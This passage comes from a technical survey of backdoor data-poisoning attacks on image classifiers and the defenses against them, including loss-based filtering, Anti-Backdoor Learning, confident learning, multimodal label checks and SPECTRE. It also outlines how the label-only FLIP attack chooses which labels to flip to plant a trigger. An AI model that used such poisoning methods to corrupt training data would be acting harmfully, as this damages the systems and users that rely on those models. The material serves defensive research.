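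Nobody can measure $m$ or $a$ in a real network, so the table's numbers are not predictions about actual attacks. The useful part is the dependence on $r$, which implies that, for a fixed trigger, more poisoned examples should move the group from high loss to low loss.

### The same trigger at different rates

In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) poisoned CIFAR-10 images by blending in a random noise pattern. They found that the poisoned images were harder to learn than clean ones at low poisoning rates and easier to learn at high rates.

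They also compared the loss of clean images with that of poisons from seven attacks, using between 25 and 1,500 poisons per attack. Networks learned some of the poisons faster than the clean images and others more slowly. Poisons from Narcissus, a clean-label attack that optimizes its trigger and poisons only 25 images, had a higher loss than clean images until epoch 10 and a lower one afterward. For an attack like this, a defender who ranks the examples by loss only once gets a different ranking depending on the epoch.

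*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a testing framework that implements many attacks and defenses, which makes their results easier to compare. Its experiments on CIFAR-10 varied both the poisoning rate and the strength of the trigger. In most cases, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean images, and it fell even faster with more poisoned images or a stronger trigger.

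BadNets was again an exception. In some of its runs, the poisoned images had no lower training loss than the clean images, even though the backdoor worked well on test images. Wu and colleagues suggest that the patch was so small that random cropping cut it off during training.

This is plausible because random cropping often removes the patch. A common form of augmentation adds a four-pixel border to a 32-by-32 image and then cuts out a random 32-by-32 window. A 3-by-3 patch in the corner of the original image survives intact in only 25 of the 81 possible windows and disappears completely in 32. A stamped image of a dog that loses its patch is an ordinary mislabeled image, so its loss is high. These crops raise the average loss of the poisons even if the network has learned the patch perfectly. Test images aren't cropped at random, so the patch stays in place and the attack succeeds.

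This suggests that defenders who rely on high loss could improve their filter with little extra computation. They could compute the loss on several crops of each image and check whether it jumps when a corner is missing. This would not help against a pattern that covers the whole image.

Wu and colleagues also counted "forgetting events", in which a network classifies a training example correctly after one epoch and wrongly after the next. Networks rarely forgot a poison once they had learned it. A defender who starts small-loss filtering after the network has learned the trigger therefore can't count on the poisons' loss rising again on its own. The defender has to start over with fresh weights, as trimmed loss does, or make the network unlearn the trigger.

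### A model that has not seen the poisons

All of these measurements come from networks trained on the poisoned examples. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, point out that a model trained only on the clean part of the dataset should have a high loss on the poisoned examples. Their labels contradict their images, and a model that has never seen the trigger can't use it to predict those labels.

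The linear illustration also shows this. Without poisons in the training set, the trigger weight stays at zero and the classifier treats a stamped dog like any other dog, so the label "cat" has a high loss however strong the trigger is. Premise 2 is therefore much more likely to hold when the model used to compute the loss has learned nothing from the poisons, as in the experiment by Turner and colleagues with 1,024 trusted images.

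Trusted images are hard to find when the entire dataset comes from an untrusted source. Zeng and colleagues tested five automatic ways of picking them from poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Each method chose 100 images per class, and its score was the share of clean images among the 100 from the target class. Across four attacks, ten of the twenty scores were lower than random selection's.

One method relies on poisoned images having low loss. It trains a network for five epochs and picks the images with the highest loss as clean. One of the attacks flipped labels without adding a trigger, so about one in six images in the target class was mislabeled. Random selection would pick 83 clean images out of 100, but the high-loss rule picked only 69 clean ones. The mislabeled images had no trigger to lower their loss, so the rule picked many of them as clean.

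Against BadNets, the same rule scored 67.0%, compared with 66.7% for random selection. A third of the images in the target class were poisoned in that test. Even with thousands of poisoned images, a single early loss measurement did not distinguish them from clean ones.

A few poisoned images in the trusted set can ruin the defense that relies on it. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual frequencies in images. It found 99.95% of the poisons when it had 100 clean reference images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was a poison. In another test, a method for removing backdoors from trained models reduced the attack success rate to 13% with 1,000 clean images, but the rate was 82% when eight of the 1,000 were poisons.

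People are better than the automatic methods at finding poisons, at least when the labels are wrong. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 annotators from three data-labeling companies and had each of them check 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. For attacks that changed both the image and the label, the annotators missed 10.8% of the poisons. Across the study, they wrongly flagged 9.1% of the clean images. At those rates, annotators who checked every image in the running example would miss about 27 of the 250 stamped dogs and wrongly flag about 4,500 clean images.

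Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, turns their point about clean training data into a search. It looks for a subset $B$ such that a model trained on $B$ has the highest possible loss on everything else:

$$\max_B\ \sum_{i\notin B}\ell_{\theta(B)}(x_i,\tilde y_i),\qquad \theta(B)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{i\in B}\ell_\theta(x_i,\tilde y_i).$$

The subset must contain at least half of the data and the same number of images from every class. Unlike in trimmed loss, including poisons in the subset worsens the objective. If $B$ contains some of the stamped dogs, the model learns the patch and also has a low loss on the stamped dogs outside $B$. The total is higher if $B$ contains none of them.

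Because trying every subset is impossible, Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, which a small second network computes from the image's loss. It trains several pairs of networks with different random seeds, combines the image weights they produce, and selects the images with the highest combined weights. In experiments with a wide range of attacks, every selected image was clean. Meta-Sift produces only a small trusted set, so the defender still needs another method to find the poisons or remove the backdoor.

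### Deleting the wrong examples

A defender who is wrong about whether poisoned examples have high or low loss can make the attack stronger. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images contains 5,000 poisons, all with low loss, and a small-loss filter discards the 10,000 images with the highest loss. Every discarded image is clean, so all 5,000 poisons are still among the remaining 40,000 images, and the poisoning rate rises from 10% to 12.5%.

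In the linear illustration, this change lowers the threshold for $a^2$ from 16 to 12, which makes the trigger even easier for the next model to learn. The filter has also removed the hardest clean images, which a network needs in order to learn the boundaries between classes.

Deleting the examples with the lowest loss can also fail if the poisoned examples have high loss. Alex and colleagues tested a modified version of Anti-Backdoor Learning that deletes the 15% of images with the lowest loss and trains a new model on the rest. On CIFAR-10, with one attack at a time, the attack success rate averaged 81% over seven attacks, compared with 79% without any defense. The poisoning rate in these tests was typically around 1%, or about 500 images. If those images all have high loss, deleting the 7,500 images with the lowest loss removes none of them.

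A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell from a single loss ranking whether to remove the examples with the highest loss or the lowest. Removing both would cover either case, but it would also discard many clean images and miss poisoned ones with average loss.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues considered deleting the images whose loss falls fastest, the obvious defense if networks learn the poisons first, but rejected it for two reasons. First, the low loss of the poisons in their plots is an average, so some individual poisons still have a high loss. Attacks such as Dynamic can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisons, so if the dataset contains 5,000, a filter would have to catch at least 98% of them. Second, many clean images also reach a low loss if training goes on for long enough, for example beyond epoch 20, and the filter then deletes them too.

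Anti-Backdoor Learning avoids both problems by widening the gap between the losses and then making the network unlearn the trigger. During the first 20 epochs it uses the training objective

$$\mathbb E\left[\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot \ell\,\right],\qquad \gamma=0.5.$$

Training lowers an image's loss $\ell$ as usual while it is above 0.5, but below 0.5 the sign flips and training raises the loss. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 61% for the assigned label, so the network never becomes very confident about most clean images. According to Li and colleagues, this limit doesn't hold for the poisoned images because their loss drops so much faster. After the 20 epochs, the method isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss (500 images).

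Li and colleagues tested the limit on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned by BadNets. Without the limit, only 26% of the 500 isolated images were poisons. That is better than the 10% expected from a random draw, but 370 of the suspects were clean. With the limit, all 500 were poisons. Precision was just as high at limits of 1.0 and 1.5, so the defender doesn't have to choose the value carefully.

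The method then trains on the whole dataset in the ordinary way for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy. Unlearning takes place in the last 20 epochs, with a very low learning rate. The objective is now

$$\mathbb E_{\text{kept}}[\ell]-\mathbb E_{\text{isolated}}[\ell],$$

so training lowers the loss on the 49,500 kept images and raises it on the 500 isolated ones. The kept images still include 4,500 poisons. Yet all the poisons share the same link between trigger and target class, and breaking that link on 500 images weakens it everywhere.

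This removes the need for premise 4. A filter that deletes suspects has to find nearly all the poisons, whereas unlearning needs only a small, pure sample of them. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on BadNets:

| What the defender does with the suspects | Share isolated | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 100% | 85.4% |
| Deletes them and retrains from scratch | 1% | 100% | 85.2% |
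| Deletes them and retrains from scratch | 20% | 11.2% | 86.0% |
| Unlearns them | 1% | 3.0% | 86.1% |

Deletion works if the defender isolates enough images. But deleting 20% of a dataset that contains 5,000 poisoned images also removes at least 5,000 clean ones.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced the average attack success rate from 98% to 8%. The highest remaining success rates were 30% for an attack that combines existing features of images, 18% for Dynamic and 16% for Blend. Li and colleagues suspect that patterns like Blend's are hard to isolate because they mix with the background, and clean photographs can contain similar patterns.

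These results are mostly for a poisoning rate of 10%. At 1%, the method still reduced the success rate of BadNets from 99.5% to 3.0%, which seems hard to reconcile with the failures that Alex and colleagues saw. However, they deleted the suspected examples instead of unlearning them, because unlearning was unstable in their tests, and they used a different network and training settings. Neither paper isolates the cause of the difference.

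The isolation step can also fail abruptly. In one clean-label test by Wu and colleagues, all 500 isolated images were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%. At the 5% rate, the method unlearned clean images in its final epochs and left the backdoor in place.

### Combining and sharpening the signals

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) treats a high loss and a fast fall in loss as signs of poisoning at different stages. It starts from ten trusted images per class. The network trains on the images currently classified as clean with their labels and on the rest without labels, much as in DivideMix. The network therefore has little chance to learn the trigger, so the poisoned images keep a high loss and stay out of the clean group.

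Difficult clean images also have a high loss at this point. To separate them from the poisoned images, the method trains a temporary copy of the network on all the labels for one epoch. The loss of the poisoned images drops sharply because the trigger is easy to learn. The loss of the difficult clean images drops less, so the method adds those images to the clean group. Whether a low loss is suspicious therefore depends on what the network has trained on so far.

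*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* replaces the single isolation step of Anti-Backdoor Learning with several rounds, so that later rounds can correct earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, the method found 99.95% of the poisons on average and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean images. At that accuracy, the defender can delete every flagged image and lose little clean data.

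Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, go further and train a network to be as thoroughly backdoored as possible, purely to use it as a detector. They argue that this is easier than training a clean one, because a trigger is easier to learn than ten classes of photographs. Their method, HARVEY, has four stages:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs and treat the half of the images with the lowest loss as suspects.
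2. Train a new network on the suspects while making it unlearn the other images. Use it to split the dataset again, and repeat for a number of rounds with the most suspicious images as the new training set.
3. Use the network from the first round to rescue clean images from the list of suspects.
4. Train the final model on the images that remain.

By the later rounds, the detector has learned little besides the trigger, so poisons have a low loss and most clean images have a high one. The main exception is clean images of the target class, which also have a low loss because the network predicts that class for almost everything. The third stage is meant to recover these images.

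HARVEY measures the loss differently from the other methods. Its "reverse cross-entropy" works out to

$$C\,(1-p(\tilde y\mid x)),$$

where $C$ is a constant. This ranks the images in exactly the same order as ordinary cross-entropy, because both fall as the probability $p$ rises. The advantage is that the scale has a fixed upper end. Setting the cutoff at $C/2$ means that an image is suspect if the detector gives its label a probability above 50%, and the defender does not need to estimate how many poisons there are.

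Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and the 200-class Tiny ImageNet. Five attacks had a poisoning rate of 10%, and the sixth was a clean-label attack. HARVEY kept the attack success rate below 2% in every case. On CIFAR-10, with the larger of two networks, its clean accuracy averaged 93.6%, almost the same as without a defense. Anti-Backdoor Learning averaged 88.5% in that comparison, and one attack still succeeded against it 56% of the time.

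HARVEY's filter was imprecise in those CIFAR-10 tests, where about a third of the images it discarded were clean. Its accuracy came from catching nearly all the poisons while losing only clean images that the final model could do without. The first stage still depends on the poisons having a low loss, because the detector can specialize in them only if they are common among the initial suspects. At a poisoning rate of 10%, they usually are. The results are much weaker evidence about 250 stamped dogs, which might not start out among the suspects.

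### Following the loss over time

Alex and colleagues drop the assumption that poisoned examples have consistently high or consistently low loss. They wanted a defense for datasets that several attackers have poisoned independently, which is plausible for data collected from the internet. A single ranking by loss is especially unreliable for such datasets, because networks may learn one trigger quickly and another slowly. Even if all the triggers are easy to learn, the poisoned examples from one attack may take up all the lowest places and hide those from the other attacks.

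Their method, BaDLoss, needs 250 images that the defender knows to be clean. It trains a network on the whole dataset for 30% of the usual number of epochs and records each image's loss after every epoch. On CIFAR-10 that gives a list of up to 30 numbers per image, its loss trajectory:

$$s_i=\big(\ell_1(x_i,\tilde y_i),\ \ell_2(x_i,\tilde y_i),\ \dots,\ \ell_{30}(x_i,\tilde y_i)\big).$$

BaDLoss compares this list with those of the trusted images and finds the 50 closest. The suspicion score is the average logarithm of the distance to those 50. An image can score high because its loss fell too fast, too slowly, or one and then the other, as with Narcissus. The method deletes the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

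With seven simultaneous attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 81% without a defense and 8% with BaDLoss. Another table in the paper gives 11% instead of 8%, mainly because its result for the random noise pattern is different. Deleting low-loss images, as in the modified Anti-Backdoor Learning, left the average at 64%. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, BaDLoss reduced the average over five simultaneous attacks from 89% to 16%.

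Only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisons in the test with seven attacks, so deleting 40% discards at least 16,000 clean images. Clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 88.4%. When Alex and colleagues deleted only 10% of the images, which could in principle have covered every poison, the average attack success rate was still 82%. Many clean images evidently had stranger trajectories than the poisons did, which is the problem premise 3 describes.

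BaDLoss also deletes a larger share of clean images from small classes than from large ones. On a dataset of German traffic signs with very uneven class sizes, it rejected 25.5% of the clean images in the largest classes and 52.5% in the smallest. A network has few chances to learn a rare sign, so its loss on that sign tends to be erratic and looks abnormal compared with its loss on the trusted images.

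Loss trajectories can also fail to distinguish poisons from clean examples. In the linear illustration, if $ra^2$ equals $2(1-2r)m^2$, the two groups have the same loss after every step of training. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle if an attacker picks a poisoning rate at which the poisons' trajectories match those of clean images.

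## Confident learning: pruning by estimated label errors

Most of the methods so far compute an example's loss with a network trained on that example. Confident learning avoids this by checking each label with a model that was trained on other parts of the dataset and so cannot have memorized it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described the method in *Confident Learning* (2019) and released it as a free software package, cleanlab. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) calls it a staple of the field.

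### From predictions to a list of errors

Confident learning needs each example's assigned label and class probabilities from a model that did not train on that example. The defender can get these probabilities through cross-validation, which divides the dataset into equal parts, called folds. The defender trains a model on all but one fold, uses it to predict class probabilities for the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has predictions. Northcutt and colleagues used four folds.

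Networks are often more confident about some classes than others, so each class gets its own threshold. If $X_j$ is the set of examples labeled $j$ and $\hat p(j\mid x)$ is the held-out probability of class $j$, the threshold is the average probability of $j$ among those examples:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j\mid x).$$

An example probably belongs to class $j$ if its probability for $j$ is at least $t_j$. If it meets the threshold for several classes, the method picks the most probable one, and if it meets none, the method does not count it. The counts go into a table $C$, the "confident joint", where $C[i][j]$ is the number of examples that are labeled $i$ but probably belong to $j$.

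Here is a small example with eight images, one of which is a dog mislabeled "cat":

| Image | Label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cat | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat |
| 2. Cat | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat |
| 3. Blurry cat | cat | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| 4. Dog | cat | 0.15 | 0.85 | dog |
| 5. Dog | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| 6. Dog | dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | dog |
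| 7. Dog | dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | dog |
| 8. Blurry dog | dog | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |

The threshold for "cat" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.15, which is 0.65. The threshold for "dog" is 0.75. Neither blurry image reaches a threshold, so the counts are:

| Label | Probably cat | Probably dog |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 |
| dog | 0 | 3 |

The method then scales each row to make up for the uncounted images. Four images have the label "cat" but the first row counts only three, so its entries become 2.67 and 1.33. The method therefore estimates 1.33 label errors among the eight images, or 17%, when there is actually one, or 12.5%.

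Northcutt and colleagues tested five rules for choosing which examples to delete:

1. Delete every example whose most probable class differs from its label. This is the baseline, and it doesn't use the thresholds.
2. Delete the examples that the table counts under a class other than their label. This is the default rule in the paper.
3. For each label, delete the examples with the lowest probability for that label, up to the estimated number of errors.
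4. For each pair of classes $i$ and $j$, delete the examples labeled $i$ with the largest gap $\hat p(j\mid x)-\hat p(i\mid x)$, again up to the estimated number.
5. Delete only the examples that both rule 3 and rule 4 select.

The first rule deletes images 4 and 8, although image 8 is labeled correctly. The other rules delete only image 4 (if 1.33 is rounded down). The final model then trains on the remaining images, with extra weight on classes that lost many examples.

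The table also helps in understanding a dataset. For ImageNet, it gave an estimate of 645 missile images labeled "projectile", a broader class.

### A noise model with no place for triggers

Confident learning assumes that label noise is class-dependent, so the image itself makes no difference:

$$p(\tilde y\mid y,x)=p(\tilde y\mid y).$$

In the running example, 250 of the 5,000 dog images, or 5%, have the label "cat". The chance of getting that label was 100% for dogs with the patch and zero for the rest, whereas under the assumption it was 5% for every dog, with or without the patch.

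Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds every label error if the predicted probabilities equal the error rates for the true class and correct labels are common enough. A model that met this condition would give every dog a 5% probability of "cat" and a 95% probability of "dog", and the method would find all 250 poisons. Another theorem allows for inaccurate predictions, as long as the inaccuracies don't move a probability across its threshold. A network that has learned the patch meets neither condition, because it gives a stamped dog a probability of "cat" close to 100% instead of 5%.

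The patch does predict the label "cat" in this dataset, so a model that predicts the assigned labels more accurately is worse at finding the poisons, and this is not a flaw in the network's training.

The assumption is also wrong for human mistakes, which depend on the image, but the method often works on them anyway. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with human and random errors. The method's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, was between 0.967 and 0.998, and 92–97% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

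Confident learning did much worse on RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents. The audit *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of 40,000 test pages. Confident learning estimated the share at 2–6%, depending on which of eleven models supplied the predictions, and with default settings it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. One possible reason is that some mistakes recur on pages of the same kind, so a model can learn them from the training data and repeat them on new pages. Mislabeled backdoor data would be an extreme case of this pattern, because the trigger recurs with the wrong label.

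### Why held-out predictions don't help

Held-out prediction solves the problem of memorization, but a backdoor doesn't depend on memorizing individual images. The attack is designed to make the network learn a rule, "patch means cat", and apply it to images it has never seen.

Suppose an attacker plants 500 poisons and the defender uses five folds. Each fold contains about 100 poisons, so each model trains on about 400. The poisoning rate in its training data is still 1%, because the split removes clean images in the same proportion. If 400 poisons are enough for the model to learn the trigger, it predicts "cat" for most of the 100 poisons in the held-out fold. This happens for every fold, so the cross-validated predictions match nearly all of the false labels.

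If the dog in image 4 of the small example has a patch and the held-out model gives it a 97% probability of "cat", the threshold for "cat" rises to 0.855 and the image still passes it. The table then counts three cats and three dogs, all matching their labels, so the estimated number of errors is zero. Ranking the images for human review would not help either, because the poisoned dog now looks like the most typical cat in the dataset and a reviewer would reach it last.

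A held-out poison is a new image with the trigger, so the share of poisons whose labels match the model's predictions should be close to the attack success rate. Zhu and colleagues measured that rate for six attacks with 450 poisons in CIFAR-10, a proportion close to 400 poisons in 40,000 images. The last column uses their figures to estimate roughly how many of the 500 false labels would survive cross-validation.

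| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate | False labels confirmed, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | White square in a corner | 91.8% | 459 |
| Blended | Faint cartoon over the image | 74.0% | 370 |
| SIG | Faint wave pattern | 99.6% | 498 |
| TrojanNN | Logo-shaped pattern | 100% | 500 |
| SSBA | Different faint noise for each image | 72.9% | 364 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 13.2% | 66 |

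Confident learning might delete most of the WaNet poisons, but at this poisoning rate WaNet barely creates a backdoor anyway. In general, the method can find poisons only to the extent that the attack fails on held-out images. This also applies to attacks with very few poisons. If an attacker plants 20 and each model trains on 16 of them, the models may well not learn the trigger, but a model trained on all 20 probably wouldn't either.

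If 500 poisons are enough for a backdoor but 400 are not, the predictions of models trained on four of the five folds will contradict the false labels in the fifth, and the defender can delete those images. With two folds, each model trains on only about 250 poisons, so it is less likely to learn the backdoor. But it also trains on only half of the clean images, so its predictions are less accurate and more correct labels look wrong. Repeating the whole procedure could help against attacks like Blended, where the first round might delete up to 130 poisons and so weaken the trigger for the next. Against SIG and TrojanNN, the first round would find almost nothing to delete.

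The argument fails completely if the predictions come from a model that never trained on the suspect data and so never learned the trigger.

### Detectors on a dataset with both problems

Zhu and colleagues tested confident learning directly on triggered images. They built versions of CIFAR-10 with 4,500 poisons (500 from every class except the target) and about 5,000 ordinary label errors. They then ran several detectors on these datasets and trained new networks on the data each detector kept. The figures below are averages over the six attacks.

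| Detector | Built to find | Bad examples found | Clean examples flagged | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 97.5% |
| Confident learning | Label errors | 36.3% | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| CORES | Label errors | 48.3% | 4.7% | 96.9% |
| BHN | Label errors | 69.6% | 1.3% | 84.6% |
| SimiFeat-V | Label errors | 75.1% | 4.9% | 76.8% |
| Spectral signatures | Poisons | 51.9% | 49.6% | 91.9% |
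| SCAn | Poisons | 46.3% | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| Confusion training | Poisons | 47.3% | 0.6% | 12.6% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that neither kind of detector can handle the mixture. Confident learning, for instance, had found 85% of the errors in a dataset with only random label noise. But "bad examples found" combines poisons and honest errors, which hides a difference between the two kinds of detector. A perfect poison detector that ignored honest errors would score 47%, almost exactly what SCAn and confusion training scored. The low attack success rates after retraining show that they found most of the poisons. They missed the honest errors, so the clean accuracy of the retrained networks stayed at about 86%.

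The label-error detectors did not remove the backdoor. Confident learning flagged about 3,450 bad examples, fewer than the number of accidental label errors, so it may have found hardly any poisons. Cleaning lowered the attack success rate only from 96.2% to 95.9% against BadNets, its best case.

The test may understate how well confident learning works. Zhu and colleagues describe training one network on the dirty dataset and passing its predictions to cleanlab, but they do not mention cross-validation. With held-out predictions, cleanlab might have found more of the ordinary label errors, but probably not many more poisoned examples, since with five folds each model would still have trained on about 3,600 of them.

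SimiFeat-V compares an image's label with the labels of the ten images whose features are most similar. It reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 1.2%. Against WaNet, it found 87.5% of the bad examples and so missed at most about 1,190 poisons, but the attack still succeeded 93% of the time. Premise 4 clearly fails here, because the backdoor survived even though the detector found most of the poisons.

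The result for BHN is more surprising, because BHN relies on a network trained on trusted images, here 20% of the dataset. That network should disagree with the poisons' labels, as premise 2 requires. However, BHN uses a statistical test designed to limit false alarms, and it missed about three in ten bad examples. A clean model is therefore not enough if the cutoff for deletion is too cautious.

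More recent work has barely extended this test. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MISF*, ran confident learning on aerial photographs and pictures of pets, but only with ordinary label errors. With 20% random errors, confident learning flagged 58% of the wrong labels and 58% of the correct ones, no better than chance. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, tried cleanlab on a label-only backdoor, and it also failed to isolate the poisoned examples.

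### Asking a model that never saw the labels

Zhu and colleagues' own method, Versatile Data Cleanser, uses multimodal models, which take both images and text as input. None of these models trains on the suspect dataset. For CIFAR-10, the method works as follows:

1. A language model writes four yes-or-no questions for each class, to which the answer should be "yes" if the label is correct. For "airplane", one might be whether the object is designed to fly.
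2. A multimodal model answers the four questions about the image and also responds to two general requests to describe it.
3. A simple text search checks the yes-or-no answers, and the language model checks whether each description matches the label.
4. The method deletes the image if fewer than half of the six responses fit the label.

If an image of a dog is stamped with the trigger and labeled "cat", the questions are about cats, so most of the answers should be "no" and both descriptions should mention a dog. Adding more poisoned images would not change these answers, because the method does not learn from the dataset.

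Versatile Data Cleanser detected 99.9% of the poisons in CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 2.75% of the clean images. The detection rate was nearly the same with 450 poisons as with 4,500, and it was at least 99.5% for every attack. In the tests with 4,500 poisons and no added label noise, retraining on the remaining images reduced the average attack success rate from 98.0% to 1.6%, with a clean accuracy of 93.2%. On the dataset with both poisons and added label noise, the attack success rate was 2.0%. In the running example, a false-alarm rate of 2.75% would remove about 1,370 clean images along with the 250 poisons, but CIFAR-10 is large enough that this loss would matter little.

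The quality of the outside model matters. Zhu and colleagues also tried a simpler check using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They flagged an image if its similarity to the phrase "a photo of" followed by its label was below a fixed cutoff. This check found only 28–52% of the CIFAR-10 poisons. On a set of ten dog breeds, it found at most 12.5%, while the question-based method found 98.7%.

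CLIP can still be enough if the defender doesn't have to find every poisoned image. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a network on the suspect data and compute two losses for every image, one from CLIP and one from the network after five epochs. They treat an image as suspect if its CLIP loss is unusually high, which suggests a wrong label, or if its network loss is unusually low, which suggests a trigger that the network learned quickly. The network-loss test also applies to clean-label attacks, which Versatile Data Cleanser cannot detect because the labels match the images.

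The defense then makes the network unlearn the suspect images, as Anti-Backdoor Learning does, while CLIP's predictions guide the network toward the right classes. Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%. The defense also worked when CLIP itself had a backdoor, and with a version of CLIP that was only 7.5% accurate. CLIP's label check can't have contributed much in the latter case, so the defense probably relied mostly on the low-loss test and the unlearning.

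Specialized images are harder for outside models to classify. Chen and colleagues had the multimodal model BLIP sort aerial photographs into 45 types of scene and pets into 37 breeds, and flagged every image where its answer differed from the label. This caught 97–99.9% of the poisoned images but also flagged half of the clean ones. In datasets with ordinary label errors, deleting the flagged images before training lowered accuracy on the aerial photographs from 86% to 65%.

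Their own method, MISF, adapts a detector to the dataset. It first trains a classifier on 500 computer-generated images per class and a small set of trusted photographs. The classifier then accepts images from the suspect dataset if it confidently predicts their assigned labels, trains on them, and repeats the process. MISF found at least 99.3% of the poisons in every test and wrongly flagged 3–5% of the clean images. Unlike Versatile Data Cleanser, it trains on part of the suspect data, so it stays independent of the poisons only if it accepts almost none in the early rounds. If the classifier accepted enough poisons to learn the trigger, it would start to accept the rest.

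## Backdoors made only of changed labels

Label cleaning should be most likely to work against a label-only backdoor. The training images are all genuine and none contains the trigger, so each poison is an ordinary photograph with the wrong label, which is what cleaning methods are designed to find. The training data also contains no patch that a network could use to predict the false labels. Such patches were the main problem for confident learning on triggered images.

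### How changed labels plant a trigger

Jha and colleagues call their attack FLIP, for "Flipping Labels to Inject Poison". It exploits the fact that a network learns through many small changes to its weights, and that quite different batches of images can cause nearly the same change. If clean images with certain wrong labels move the weights in the same direction as stamped images would, the network acquires the backdoor without ever training on the trigger. To find those labels, the attacker needs a copy of the training images and takes three steps:

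1. Train an "expert" network with an ordinary backdoor, using stamped and relabeled images, and save its weights at regular intervals.
2. Pick a set of saved weights $\theta_k$ and compute two alternative training steps from it. One uses a batch that includes stamped images and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the clean versions of the same images, with adjustable labels, and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. Adjust the labels to bring the two results closer together, and repeat with other saved weights.
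3. Step 2 gives each image a score for every class. Find the images where a wrong class beats the correct one by the largest margin, and change their labels to that class.

The quantity that step 2 reduces is

$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}.$$

If the mismatch were zero at every step, training on the changed labels would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly. In practice the match is imperfect, but it doesn't have to be very close for the backdoor to work. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a trigger that adds a faint wave pattern to images of trucks so that the network classifies them as deer. The last column is for a cruder attack that picks truck images at random and labels them "deer".

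| Labels changed | Clean accuracy, FLIP | Attack success, FLIP | Attack success, random trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | – |
| 150 | 92.3% | 12.4% | – |
| 300 | 92.1% | 54.9% | – |
| 500 | 91.7% | 87.2% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.7% | 99.4% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 89.9% | 99.8% | 23.0% |

The random attack reaches a 95% success rate only with 5,000 changed labels. At that point, every truck in the training set is labeled "deer", so the network never learns the class "truck" and clean accuracy drops to 83%. Jha and colleagues also tried relabeling the images whose pixels most resemble the wave pattern. With 1,500 labels, that attack succeeded 32% of the time, so FLIP must do more than find images that resemble the trigger.

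FLIP is less effective in some settings. With a trigger of three discolored pixels, changing 1,500 labels gave an attack success rate of only 30%. Against VGG-19, a different type of network, the wave pattern reached 70%, and an attacker who had only a fifth of the training images reached 22%. The attack takes little computation, though. Jha and colleagues estimate that computing the labels can take less than an hour on one graphics processor.

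### SPECTRE and its predecessors

Jha and colleagues tested three defenses that examine the internal representations of a network trained on the suspect data, which are the lists of numbers a hidden layer computes for each image. One defense splits a class into two clusters and treats one as suspect. Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, finds the direction in which the representations of a class vary most and deletes the images that lie farthest out along it. With 1,000 changed labels, FLIP still succeeded 96% of the time after clustering and 98% after spectral signatures. The third defense, SPECTRE, reduced FLIP's success rate to 1.3%.

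Spectral signatures can fail because the direction of greatest variation often reflects ordinary differences between clean images. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, deal with this by first estimating how the clean images vary. They compress each representation to a vector $h$ with fewer dimensions and estimate the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean images in a class, using a statistical method that a small share of bad examples can't distort much. Then they rescale every image in the class:

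$$\tilde h=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\hat\mu).$$

The clean images now vary about equally in all directions, so any direction with extra variation probably owes it to the poisons. The suspicion score gives more weight to those directions:

$$\tau=\frac{\tilde h^\top Q\,\tilde h}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{4\,(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the rescaled images, poisons included. SPECTRE deletes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender's estimate of the number of poisons, and the defender trains a new network on the rest.

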